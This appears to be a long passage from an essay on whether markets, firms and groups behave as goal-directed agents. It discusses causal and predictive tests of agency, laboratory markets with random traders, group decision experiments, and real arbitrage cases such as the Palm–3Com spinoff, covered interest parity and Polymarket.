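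An economist might model the market without the traders, recording only the number of crates sold and the traders' combined gain, which is the mushrooms' value to the buyers minus the growers' costs and the tax. Sales respond to the tax, but they would stop responding if a sponsor guaranteed each trader a fixed gain, because nobody would then have a reason to change their orders. So sales pass both checks as a decision, with the combined gain as the goal. Someone who chose the number of crates to maximize the combined gain would also match actual sales, choosing 60 without the tax and 54 with it.

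Now suppose there is no tax, but transporting each crate by lorry does 5 dollars' worth of harm, spread evenly over the 1,000 traders. This reduces the combined gain by as much as the tax did, so an agent pursuing the combined gain would again cut sales to 54 crates. But someone who trades a crate bears only half a cent of the harm it causes, so sales stay at almost exactly 60. The market responds to costs that fall on the people making a trade, but hardly at all to costs that fall on everyone else. By the adaptation criterion, it is therefore not an agent that acts for the combined gain, although it looks like one as long as traders bear all the costs they cause.

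A contract limiting sales is unlikely to gain the traders enough to cover the cost of drawing it up, though Wentworth and Lorell might expect them to sign one. Cutting sales from 60 crates to 54 would raise the combined gain of the 1,000 traders by 15 dollars a day, or one and a half cents each.

### How the choice of variables changes the answer

A model can legitimately leave out the parts of a system. Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure to the same kind of actor-critic program that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse. When their model includes the critic's scores, they find two agents, the actor and the critic. If engineers change how actions affect the world, the critic's scoring rule changes in response, but the actor's rule stays the same if the scoring rule is held fixed. A coarser model, which includes only the action, its effect and the reward, contains a single agent that acts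 to get the reward.

They regard both models as accurate. An analyst who includes the critic but treats the actor as a mere mechanism makes a mistake, because the only agent left in her model is one whose goal is to predict the reward. She would wrongly conclude that the program isn't trying to influence the reward.

A supermarket chain might work in the same way. Suppose its buyers order whatever its forecasters expect to be most profitable, and the chain pays the forecasters only for accuracy. If the climate becomes wetter, the forecasts change and the chain orders more umbrellas, even though neither the buyers nor the forecasters need to care about profit. We can describe the chain as one agent because the forecasts cover everything that affects its profit, but in the mushroom market, each trader's own gain doesn't include most of the harm from the lorries.

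The procedure can also merge separate agents. Kenton and colleagues consider a person and a robot that work toward the same outcome. The person knows what she wants, while the robot has to infer it from her actions. Because the procedure groups decisions by the goals they serve, it counts the two as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and suggest that a later version might distinguish the person from the robot by what each knows or remembers when acting.

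The same error would occur with two business partners who share all their profits. Suppose each has to drive to a market in either Leeds or York and can't contact the other. They will earn 2,000 dollars if both go to York, 1,000 if both go to Leeds, and nothing if they go to different cities, because one has the stall and the other has the goods. If each expects the other to go to Leeds, both go there, and neither could do better by changing plans alone. A single person who controlled both vans would send them to York. Sharing a goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the partners act as one agent.

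The procedure does not detect some agents because they influence others through a known policy. A company gains nothing from writing an honest reference for a worker who has already left, but if it is known for honest references, its current workers may try harder. The reference affects only the former worker's future, so in a model of one worker and one reference, the procedure would not classify writing it as a decision. Kenton and colleagues describe an abstract case with this structure and leave the solution to later work.

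Even the labels "decision" and "goal" depend on what the model includes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a thermometer that is built from a blueprint and then gives correct or incorrect readings. If a model includes all three, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the goal. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Similarly, a board might approve a plan that determines a price list, which in turn determines profit. An observer who never sees the profit will conclude that the board's goal was the price list.

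### Selection among firms that never change

A firm whose price never changes can still be part of an industry that adapts. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Before long, everyone still moving would be on that road. If the stations moved to another road, the traffic would shift there without any traveller changing route, because cars stranded on that road could start again while the others ran out of petrol. Alchian argued that profit likewise determines which firms survive.

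Milton Friedman made a related argument in 1953. A tree's leaves grow as if each were seeking as much sunlight as possible, although they don't seek anything. Firms that don't behave roughly as if they were maximizing profit will lose money and tend to disappear, so economists may treat the survivors as maximizers whatever their managers are thinking.

Suppose three shops in different towns charge 18, 30 and 42 dollars and never change their prices. Each has the same demand and unit cost as our original firm and pays 200 dollars a week in rent. After rent, they earn 312, 600 and 312 dollars a week. Then demand in every town changes to 100 − 4P. The shops that charge 30 and 42 dollars sell nothing and close. The 18-dollar shop earns 24 dollars a week and survives. The average price has fallen from 30 dollars to 18, close to the new most profitable price of 17.50, without any shop changing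 its price. If the government had guaranteed all three shops the same profit, they would all have stayed open and the average would still be 30. So the group passes the test with profit as its goal, although no individual shop does.

The thermostat is a close parallel, since it adapts only if we count its designers as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues treat programs trained by reward the same way. A trained program usually follows a fixed policy, but training it in a different environment would have produced a different one. They conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. For a surviving shop, this process includes the closure of its competitors. Ann and Ben's betting market also adapts this way, because wealth moves to the better forecaster even though neither changes their opinion.

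Selection is less effective than deliberate design, though. An engineer who hears that a cooling machine will replace the heater can change the thermostat before anyone gets cold, whereas selection works only after firms have lost money. It also requires firms to vary enough that some survive. If the three shops had charged 28, 30 and 32 dollars, all of them would have closed.

This limits how far we can take Friedman's argument. Before demand changed, the shop that charged 30 dollars was the most successful of the three, and its price was the one a profit maximizer would have picked. An economist who concluded from this that the shop would cut its price to 17.50 dollars when demand changed would have been wrong. Selection gives us reason to think that surviving firms suited past conditions, but much less reason to think that any one of them will respond to new conditions, though some real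 firms do.

### Measures that rely on prediction

Kenton and colleagues' test needs experiments, but other researchers have tried to detect agents from behaviour alone. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of predicting a system's actions. A "device" follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an "agent" pursues one of several possible goals, with occasional mistakes. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to work out which description the behaviour favours. They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle headed straight for one balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. When it ran in circles or simply turned whenever it met a wall, they strongly favoured a device.

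The result depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Modelling the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal predicted this movement worse than modelling it as a device, but modelling it as an agent that could change goals predicted the movement much better than either. A company that changes strategy with each new chief executive might look mechanical to an observer who expected one lasting goal.

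This method could be applied to a firm's past prices without an experiment. Kenton and colleagues object that it considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a rock that happens to fit a pipe for an agent. They add that it can't work well when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a list of what the system did is then as short as any explanation by its goals.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and non-agent with a score. The score is how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, more or less competently, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes there 80% of the time. If we assume it wants cheese, our best prediction gives its actual choices an average log probability of −0.50, while random guessing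 gives −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A firm that chose the more profitable of two prices in 80% of weeks would also score 0.19.

MacDermott and colleagues regard their score as an improvement on the causal test, which they say gives only a yes-or-no answer and is hard to use in practice. They also object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so one can draw the same mouse with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only when the mechanisms are drawn. But the new score has a weakness that the causal test avoids. Our clerk, who charges three times the unit cost, would get the highest possible score for pursuing profit as long as costs and demand stayed the same. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this type of problem and suggest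 that measuring behaviour under interventions might solve it. Their score also depends on the choice of variables, and computing it requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, which is rarely possible for a company.

Neither approach distinguishes a firm that doesn't try from one that doesn't know how. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully a system uses the abilities it has. The score is the system's improvement over random choice, divided by the largest improvement its abilities allow. If our original firm picked prices at random between 10 and 50 dollars, it would earn about 533 dollars a week on average. By charging 20 dollars, it earns 600. If its staff know enough to earn 800, its score is 67/267, or about 0.25. If nobody in the firm could have found a price that earned more than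 600, its score is 1.

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested language models on building towers from blocks. They first measured each ability separately, such as estimating a block's height, and then gave the models tasks that combined these abilities. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully. For example, they often measured the blocks too few times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. One could test a company similarly by measuring how well its accountants estimate costs and its sales staff estimate demand, and then checking whether its prices use what both groups know.

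*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure can be objective, and proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. The mushroom market supports part of this argument, since whether it looked like an agent depended on which variables the economist recorded. But once she had chosen her variables and named a goal, the harm from the lorries gave a clear reason to reject her description.

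Observers can also look inside a system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model in altered environments and also examines its internal representations. The equivalent for a firm would be to read its minutes, memos and spreadsheets. An investigator who found the clerk's instructions would know that he multiplies the unit cost by three, and could predict how he would respond to a change in demand.

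## Laboratory experiments with markets and groups

The economist Vernon Smith began running classroom markets in 1955, mostly with undergraduates who called out prices for an imaginary good. He knew what each student was supposed to want because he had written it on the student's card. An experimenter can change the customers in such a market within a minute by handing out new cards, which nobody can do at will with a real company's customers.

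### Smith's double auctions

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reports ten main experiments. Each buyer had a card showing the most she could pay for one unit, and each seller had a card showing the least he could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. For five to ten minutes, any buyer or seller could shout a price, and anyone on the other side could accept it. Economists call this a double auction because both sides make offers. When the time was up, a new trading day began with the same cards.

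In the first experiment, eleven buyers had limits from 3.25 dollars down to 0.75, and eleven sellers had limits covering the same range. Supply equals demand at 2 dollars, where six units change hands and the traders gain 7.50 dollars in total. The limits did not guarantee this result. Smith points out that each buyer could have bought from the seller with the same limit, in which case all eleven pairs would have traded and nobody would have gained anything. The average price was 1.80 dollars on the first day and 2.02 by the third. The standard deviation of prices around the predicted price, which Smith used to measure convergence, fell from 11.8% of that price on the first day to 3.5% on the fifth.

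Other groups were faster or slower, and two never settled at the predicted price.

| Experiment | Predicted price | Average on first day | Average on last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate class in economics | 3.125 | 3.12 | 3.12 (day 4) |
| No seller needs more than 4 dollars | 10.75 | 5.29 | 10.90 (day 4) |
| Sellers have more to gain than buyers | 3.40 | 2.12 | 3.34 (day 6) |
| All sellers have the same limit | 3.10 | 3.53 | 3.32 (day 4) |
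| Only sellers may call out prices | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.12 (day 4) |

Sellers with low limits often sold too cheaply at first, because any price looked good to them, and held out for more once they had seen what others got. When all the sellers had the same limit of 3.10, the price stayed about 20 cents too high, since selling at 3.10 earned them nothing. The students in these experiments were not paid. When Smith repeated the experiment with the shared 3.10 limit, using real money and a bonus of about 5 cents per trade, the price reached equilibrium by the second day, and on the third day every trade was at 3.10.

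Smith also changed the cards partway through. In the graduate class, new cards for the buyers raised the predicted price from 3.125 to 3.45. The students could see that cards were changing hands but not whether demand had risen or fallen. Prices overshot to an average of 3.68 on the next day, and two sellers sold even though their costs should have kept them out of the market. The following day's average was 3.52. In another group, a fall in demand lowered the predicted price from 10.75 to about 8.75, and prices fell to an average of 9.14 within a day without overshooting.

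So these markets responded to changes that no single trader knew in full. But every student was also watching prices and revising her offers, and we can't tell from the experiments how much of the response depended on that. One way to find out is to replace the students with traders who never revise anything.

### Traders who bid at random

After the 1987 stock market crash, which many people blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by hand, six as buyers and six as sellers, and then wrote programs to trade for them. They asked him to enter a program too, and Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the one he wrote with Dan Gode had a single line of code. A seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer offered a random price between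 zero and the good's value to it. The programs had no memory and did not learn.

Twelve copies of this program captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as the students had. Prices also drifted towards the predicted range of 82 to 86 dollars. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. They found many bugs, but fixing them didn't change it. They published the result in 1993, calling the programs zero-intelligence traders. The published comparison covered five patterns of supply and demand and included a second kind of program that could also make offers at a loss (Ladley 2012, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*). When programs of the second kind traded, prices did not converge, and the programs captured no more than about 90% of the gains.

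A simpler auction shows how rules can do this work. Suppose a grower has one crate of mushrooms. One buyer values it at 10 dollars, and a large crowd of others value it at 5. Everyone bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. In a large crowd, somebody will bid almost exactly 5 dollars, so the keen buyer wins only when she bids more than that, which is half the time. On average the crate goes to someone who values it at 7.50, or 75% of the best possible. If the crowd valued the crate at only 2 dollars, giving it to one of them would be a worse mistake, but it would happen only a fifth of the time, and the average would be 8.40. In general, if the crowd's value is a fraction b of the keen buyer's, the auction achieves

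1 − b + b²

of the possible value, which is never less than 75%. If the grower instead drew a name out of a hat, the crate would almost certainly go to the crowd and achieve only b, which could be close to zero.

None of the bidders tries to get the crate to whoever values it most. The rule that the highest bid wins does this for them, because people who value the crate more can bid more. Sunder reports that letting sellers make offers too raises the guaranteed minimum from 75% to 81%, since a bad trade then requires two unlucky draws instead of one. Rules also matter to human traders. When the economist Edward Chamberlin had students wander around a classroom and haggle in pairs, prices were volatile and the students missed part of the gains, as Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, note. (Smith mentions another difference, that Chamberlin's markets lasted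 only one trading period, so nobody could learn from the first day.)

A market of random bidders therefore comes close to maximizing the total gain, although none of its members maximizes anything. But it does poorly by the adaptation criterion. New cards would change its prices, because the cards limit what each program can bid, but the prices would change in the same way if a sponsor paid every program a fixed sum regardless of its trades. The programs, like the clerk who always charges three times the unit cost, are therefore not responding for the sake of the gain.

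### What the random traders still need

Gjerstad and Shachat object that the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder treated as a budget constraint that the market enforces, actually comes from the traders. A buyer who values a crate at 10 dollars may have 50 in her purse, and the organizers can't stop her from bidding 20 unless they find out what the crate is worth to her and take away the extra money. She holds back because she doesn't want to lose money, which is a small piece of rationality. The programs without this restraint did much worse, so the high efficiency can't come from the rules alone.

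This objection seems right to me as a point about the wording of the 1993 claim, but it leaves most of the discovery standing.

 Avoiding losses takes far less skill than maximizing profit, and Sunder now says explicitly that his traders have the judgement to avoid them.

The claim about prices is weaker. Gjerstad and Shachat compared the spread of prices within a trading day. The median standard deviation was 8.53 in 150 simulated days with random traders and 1.70 with people, although the human figure leaves out each group's first five days. With random traders, prices converge during a day because the traders with the most room to bid tend to trade early and leave. The next day, those traders return and prices scatter again. Programs that used past offers to estimate which prices others would accept had a median of 1.74, close to the human figure.

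Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, show that even the average price among random traders can miss the equilibrium by a wide and predictable margin unless supply and demand are roughly mirror images. In Smith's experiment with identical sellers, for example, a random seller never asks for less than its cost of 3.10 and usually asks for more, so the average price must be above the equilibrium of 3.10, where Smith's paid students ended up. Cliff and Bruten gave their own traders a simple form of machine learning, and these traders came significantly closer to the human results.

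*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the efficiency result and finds that it relies crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol. People are not random traders, even when their markets look similar to markets of random traders. An abstract in the conference programme *ZIMI2* (2021) reports a test on a large set of classroom auctions. Random bidding explained prices better than a model of gradual learning did, the learning model explained efficiency better, and neither explained the data as a whole.

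### Bubbles in an asset with a known value

In Smith's early markets, buyers could not resell what they bought. In 1988 Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams reported experiments in which buyers could resell. In one much-copied version, students trade shares for 15 periods. After each period, every share pays 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, which averages 24 cents. After the last payment the shares are worthless. The students know all this, so they can work out that a share is worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start, and 24 cents less after each payment.

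Prices nevertheless rose well above this value and then crashed in 14 of the 22 experiments. Experience made bubbles less common but did not eliminate them. In 2008 Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith found that bubbles returned when traders who had learned to price the shares correctly faced a market with much more cash and more uncertain dividends. The traders had apparently learned how one market behaves and had to learn again when it changed.

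Trading and information were both free in these markets, so the one of Fama's conditions for efficiency that failed must have been agreement about what the information implied. A student may know that a share is worth 1.44 dollars in the tenth period and still pay 3 dollars for it, if she expects someone else to pay 3.50 in the eleventh. The price she pays then depends more on her beliefs about other traders than on her beliefs about dividends. Her purchase isn't a money pump either, since she would receive 3.60 if all six remaining dividends were 60 cents.

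Ladley describes a model by John Duffy and Utku Ünver that generates bubbles and crashes like those in the laboratory, even though its traders are programs with almost no intelligence. They choose prices partly at random and partly by copying recent ones. Each program is equally likely to buy or sell at first, but the chance that it buys falls steadily to zero. The crash is partly built in, because by the end hardly any program tries to buy.

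### Whether teams choose more consistently

Experimenters have also asked whether small groups that must decide together behave more like the textbook agent than individuals do. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter concluded in a 2012 review that groups make fewer reasoning errors and pursue their own payoffs more effectively. In the same year, Tamar Kugler, Edgar Kausel and Martin Kocher reviewed 25 years of experiments with games and found that groups usually behave more selfishly and more as game theory predicts.

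Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) directly tested whether beliefs are coherent. Students read about Linda, a politically active former philosophy student, and said whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and a feminist. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who bets as if it were more probable is open to a Dutch book.

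| Students answering | Wrong without payment | Wrong with payment for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 58% | 33% |
| After consulting one other person | 48% | 13% |
| After consulting two others | 26% | 10% |

Groups need no special ability to do this well. If one member who sees the answer always convinced the others, a group would fail only when all its members would have failed alone. For unpaid students, that would happen in 0.58² = 34% of pairs and 0.58³ = 20% of trios. The actual groups did somewhat worse, so their success could come entirely from members who understood the problem and usually managed to explain it. The result also covers only one question, which has a provably correct answer.

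When a group's choice depends on preferences, there is no correct answer for a member to point out. Bettina Rockenbach, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Barbara Mathauschek (2007) compared individuals with teams of three in choices among lotteries. The teams earned more on average while taking less risk, but their choices were no more consistent with expected utility theory than individuals' choices. The consistency result is more relevant to the coherence criterion, and it suggests that discussion corrects mistakes without necessarily producing a single utility function.

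Selfishness isn't evidence of coherence either. Someone who always gives away a fifth of her money can have consistent preferences, so a group that gives away nothing is easier to predict only for an economist who assumes that people want money. Groups also don't always act more selfishly than individuals. When Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui (1997) had pairs decide how much to give to another pair, the more generous member tended to have more influence.

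Experiments with voting support the proofs about agendas. In the 1970s Michael Levine and Charles Plott designed the agenda for a flying club's vote on which aircraft to buy, and the club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott had intended. They then tried different agendas on committees of paid students whose preferences they controlled, and could usually steer the committees' choices.

### When a group beats its best member

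Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave 760 students a code to break, in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, the students could submit a sum in letters and get the answer in letters. A clever first move is to add all ten letters. The digits total 45, so if the answer is HB, H is 4 and B is 5.

Some students worked alone and others in groups of two to five. Groups of three to five needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone, and submitted more complex sums. Pairs only matched the better of two individuals, and groups of five did no better than groups of three. The comparison was with people who had never met, so it shows that a group outperforms the best member we would expect it to have. It does not measure how well the group's actual best member would have done alone.

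Tasks are unusually favourable to groups when anyone can check a good idea as soon as somebody suggests it. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) gave groups a harder task. They divided the facts about three candidates among the members, so that the best candidate looked best only to someone who had all the facts. Most groups chose wrongly, and their members mainly discussed facts they already had in common. Prices can sometimes combine information better than discussion does. Sunder reports that double auctions in which programs judged uncertain values by biased rules of thumb reached the same equilibrium that perfect Bayesian traders would have reached.

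Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) claimed that groups have a general ability comparable to general intelligence in individuals. They studied 699 people in groups of two to five. In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three did five tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, planning a shopping trip and typing a text together. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation. The factor predicted how well a group later played draughts against a computer, and was only weakly related to the members' individual intelligence. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

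That 43% is less impressive than it sounds. If every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the largest factor in five tasks accounts for

(1 + 4r)/5

of the variation. Completely unrelated tasks would already give 20%, and 43% requires an average correlation of only about 0.29. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed the published data and argued that the factor explains little of the performance on many of the individual tasks. They also noted that groups who simply don't try will do badly at everything, which creates correlations without any general ability. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Turn-taking and the number of women made no difference.

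Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues answered in 2021 with an analysis of 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and how members worked together mattered more than how skilled they were. It seems fairly safe to say that some groups are better than others at many tasks. Researchers still dispute whether this is a property of the group or mostly the sum of its members' abilities. Even if groups do have a general ability, we could not infer from it what a group wants.

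### What the experimenter supplies

Smith's cards give each trader a fixed utility function in money, which makes a laboratory market easier to treat as a single agent than a real market. Gjerstad and Shachat prove that such a market is equivalent to an economy in which an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, so traders' demand doesn't depend on how much money they have. This satisfies Gorman's condition for a representative agent and rules out the contradictions that Carol and Dan produced when a change in price made one of them richer. The total gain is a well-defined goal only because the experimenter designed the cards that way, and this is the goal she measures against when she reports that a market captured 99% of the possible gains.

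Sunder says that random traders also do well when they exchange two goods and nobody's utility is fixed in money. They almost always reach an allocation from which no further trade would benefit both sides. But there are usually many such allocations, some better for one trader and some for the other, and random trading does not favour any of them.

The groups in these studies typically had two to five members, most of them students who met for about an hour and had equal authority. A company has managers, departments and employees who have known each other for years, and most of its members never speak to one another. The success of three people at breaking a code therefore doesn't show that three thousand would coordinate as well.

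Laboratory groups also don't have to survive. Smith came closest to imposing this requirement in a pilot session where sellers had to pay their costs before they knew whether they would find a buyer. By the fourth day, the sellers with costs of 5.00, 4.50 and 4.25 dollars had stopped producing, and the price was climbing slowly towards its predicted level of 4.50. But those sellers were students who chose to sit out a round and could return the next day with the same card, whereas a company that misjudges its costs for long enough runs out of money.

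## What records of real markets and firms show

In laboratory markets, experimenters can assign traders their values and costs, but economists studying real markets and firms have to infer what traders and managers want from what they do. Some tests require less of this inference than others. Checking whether two prices are inconsistent is mostly arithmetic, but judging whether a company charged the right price depends on an estimate of what its customers would have done at a different price.

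### Why it is hard to show that a price is wrong

The same returns can be consistent with shares having been mispriced or priced correctly. Suppose oil company shares have returned 12% a year and technology company shares 8%. If the two were equally risky, oil shares were too cheap. But if investors demanded an extra 4 points for holding oil shares because they do worst in bad times, both prices were right.

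Fama said that a test of informational efficiency also needs a theory of required returns, a difficulty he named the joint-hypothesis problem in 1991. Lamont and Thaler (2003) point out in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that traders face the same problem. Someone who buys oil shares and bets against technology shares may lose money because her model of risk was wrong.

The problem disappears when two assets are certain to pay the same amounts, because they should then have the same price under any model of risk. Comparing their prices tests the coherence criterion, but not whether the prices are well informed.

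### A company worth less than its own stake

3Com, a profitable maker of computer networks, owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public and announced that it would give the rest to its shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed at 95.06 dollars on its first day of trading, so the Palm shares due to the holder of one 3Com share were worth about 145 dollars, but the 3Com share itself closed at 81.81 dollars. These prices implied a value of minus 63 dollars a share, or minus 22 billion dollars in total, for everything else 3Com owned, although it held more than 10 dollars a share in cash and securities.

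A trader could apparently profit by buying one 3Com share and selling 1.525 Palm shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and returning them later. She would take in $63 more than she spent. 3Com would later give her the Palm shares she needed to repay the loan, and she would still own her stake in the rest of 3Com.

But she had to find Palm shares to borrow. Few were trading, and the institutions that controlled many of them had generally agreed not to lend them immediately. There is also no central exchange that matches lenders of shares with borrowers. Short sales amounted to 19% of the traded shares at the first count, 45% a month later and 148% in July. The figure can exceed 100% because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. The gap shrank as short selling grew, and it closed after 47 trading days.

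Lamont and Thaler used option prices to estimate how hard short selling was. On 17 March, when Palm cost 55.25 dollars, a trader could pay 23.63 for the right to sell one share at 55 dollars in November and collect 10 by selling someone else the right to buy one at 55. She could also borrow 52.75 and repay 55 in November. These trades would give her 39.12 dollars immediately, and in November she would owe exactly the price of one Palm share, whatever that price was. Selling a borrowed share would have brought in 55.25 for the same obligation, so traders who accepted 39.12 must have found borrowing shares extremely expensive or impossible. If we value Palm at its option price that day, the rest of 3Com was worth slightly more than zero.

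Cherkes, Jones and Spatt (2024), in *A Solution to the Palm–3Com Spinoff Puzzles*, reply that the two kinds of Palm share were different assets. The owner of a traded share could lend it for a fee that reached 60% a year, whereas 3Com couldn't legally lend the shares it held. In their simplified example, a 100-dollar share is worth 72 dollars to an owner who can't lend it, because a year of lending fees accounts for the other 28. 3Com might also have cancelled the spinoff. They cite a study of 84 cases in which a parent company was worth less than its stake in a subsidiary. In 30% of those cases, the prices never converged.

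This explains why professional traders left the gap open, but somebody still had to own each share without lending it out. At the peak, such owners held 2.5 billion dollars' worth of Palm. Cherkes and colleagues suggest they may have doubted whether 3Com would go through with the plan. Those doubts would be a reason not to buy 3Com instead, but the owners could have used options to get the same exposure to Palm in November for 23% less, whatever 3Com did. Lamont and Thaler think many of them didn't know about the options.

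The market was therefore almost impossible to exploit, even though its prices contradicted one another. Lamont made some money from brief gaps in the option prices but suspected that the opportunities were small. Palm's owners also turned down a better deal every day for weeks. Soares and Wentworth lacked this kind of evidence when they argued about whether markets take sure gains. Lamont and Thaler found five more clear cases among 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, all in technology shares.

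### Dollars, yen and the end of the quarter

Contradictions like the one in Palm shares also occur in the much larger currency market, where banks trade trillions of dollars a day. Suppose a trader borrows 1,000,000 dollars for a year at 2% and changes them into yen at 100 yen to the dollar. She lends the yen at 0% and agrees today to change them back in a year at a forward rate of 97.8. She will receive 1,022,495 dollars and owe 1,020,000, so she gains 2,495 dollars however the exchange rate moves. Economists call the condition that no such profit exists covered interest parity. Here it would require a forward rate of about 98.04, and the deviation from parity is about a quarter of a percentage point.

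Du, Tepper and Verdelhan (2018), in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, measured such gaps between the dollar and ten other major currencies. Before 2007 the gap on three-month loans was close to zero. From 2010 to 2016 it averaged 0.24 percentage points a year. The usual explanation was that banks lending in some currencies were more likely to default, so Du and colleagues repeated the calculation with one-week loans backed by safe government securities. After most trading costs, the trade for the yen was still profitable 93% of the time, with an average profit of 0.17 percentage points a year when it was.

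They traced part of the gap to bank regulation. Banks report their balance sheets to regulators at the end of each quarter, and a larger balance sheet requires more capital. The gap on one-month contracts jumped exactly one month before the end of the quarter, when new contracts began to run past the reporting date, and the gap on one-week contracts jumped exactly one week before. Three-month contracts always cross a reporting date, and their gap had no such jump.

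A rough calculation shows why a bank might ignore a riskless profit. If regulators require 3 dollars of shareholders' money for every 100 dollars on the balance sheet, the trade in our example ties up 30,000 dollars of it. Shareholders who expect 10% a year want 3,000 dollars for that, and the trade earns 2,495. The bank is right to refuse the trade, although the prices are still inconsistent. The quarterly jumps are evidence about adaptation as well as coherence, since they suggest that banks change what they do when the consequences change. But they are evidence about banks, each pursuing its own profit, and don't show that the currency market has a goal.

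The years of near-perfect parity may have been unusual. *Covered Interest Parity* (Accominotti, Cen and colleagues, 2025) collects daily prices for 19 currencies between 1921 and 2025 and finds substantial gaps in most periods with data. The exception was the mid-1990s to 2006, when banks could partly set their own capital requirements. *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve* (Borner and Sorg, Swiss National Bank, 2026) reports that the parity gap between the dollar and the Swiss franc persists, although the distortions around reporting dates have weakened since 2022.

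### Sure profits on Polymarket

In an election with three candidates, three contracts that each pay 1 dollar if a different candidate wins should together cost 1 dollar. Researchers can look for exceptions in the public trading records of Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made about 40 million dollars from such exceptions between April 2024 and April 2025. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, put the figure for the same period at 291,424 dollars.

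The two estimates differ because they count different things. Saguillo and colleagues treated all of a trader's purchases within about an hour as one trade, even if the trader left out unlikely candidates. But someone who buys two of the three contracts and then the third 40 minutes later has taken a risk in between. Gebele and colleagues required either a complete set bought within ten minutes or a set that the trader exchanged through Polymarket's own software within about ten seconds of buying it.

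They also excluded $10.6 million that Saguillo and colleagues attributed to buying or selling both "yes" and "no" on the same question. Polymarket shows these as two views of one list of orders, and in a week of data with 308 million messages, the two views disagreed only 20 times, apparently because of glitches in the feed. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) found only 7 exploitable episodes of this kind during games across 3,042 basketball markets. The smaller estimate is the better guide to coherence because it comes closer to counting only sure gains.

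Polymarket's rules make some mispricings easier to correct than others. Suppose a trader holds "no" contracts on candidates A and B in a three-way race with C. They pay 1 dollar if A or B wins and 2 dollars if C wins, the same as 1 dollar in cash plus a "yes" contract on C. Polymarket's software lets her exchange the first for the second at any time, but not the reverse, so a trader who has bought a cheap set of "yes" contracts has to wait for the result to get her money. In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 36 episodes of mispricing that traders could correct with the software and 2,098 that they couldn't. Other differences between the two kinds of contract might contribute, but the pattern fits the Palm and yen cases, where contradictions lasted because correcting them was expensive.

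### Couples and single people

To test whether a group has one utility function, we need records of what it bought at different prices. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori used Canadian household spending surveys to compare couples with people living alone.

Their test relies on a symmetry in the behaviour of any utility maximizer. Suppose restaurant meals become a dollar more expensive, and someone gets just enough extra income to be as well off as before. If she then goes to the cinema two more times a year, she must also eat out two more times a year if cinema tickets instead become a dollar more expensive and she is compensated in the same way. The two responses are equal because both are the same second derivative of the cost of reaching a given level of utility.

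The data rejected this symmetry for couples but not for single people. Couples' spending also depended on which partner received the income, although only the total should matter to a household with a single utility function.

Browning and Chiappori then tested a looser theory. They assumed that a couple never misses a change that would benefit both partners, but that the weight it gives each partner's wishes can depend on prices and incomes. A higher price for restaurant meals, for instance, might give more weight to the wishes of the partner who cooks. All the asymmetry must then come from changes in one number, the weight, so the couple's table of responses must equal a symmetric table plus a table of rank one. With four goods or fewer, any asymmetry fits this description, so the test needs at least five. The couples' spending was consistent with the looser theory.

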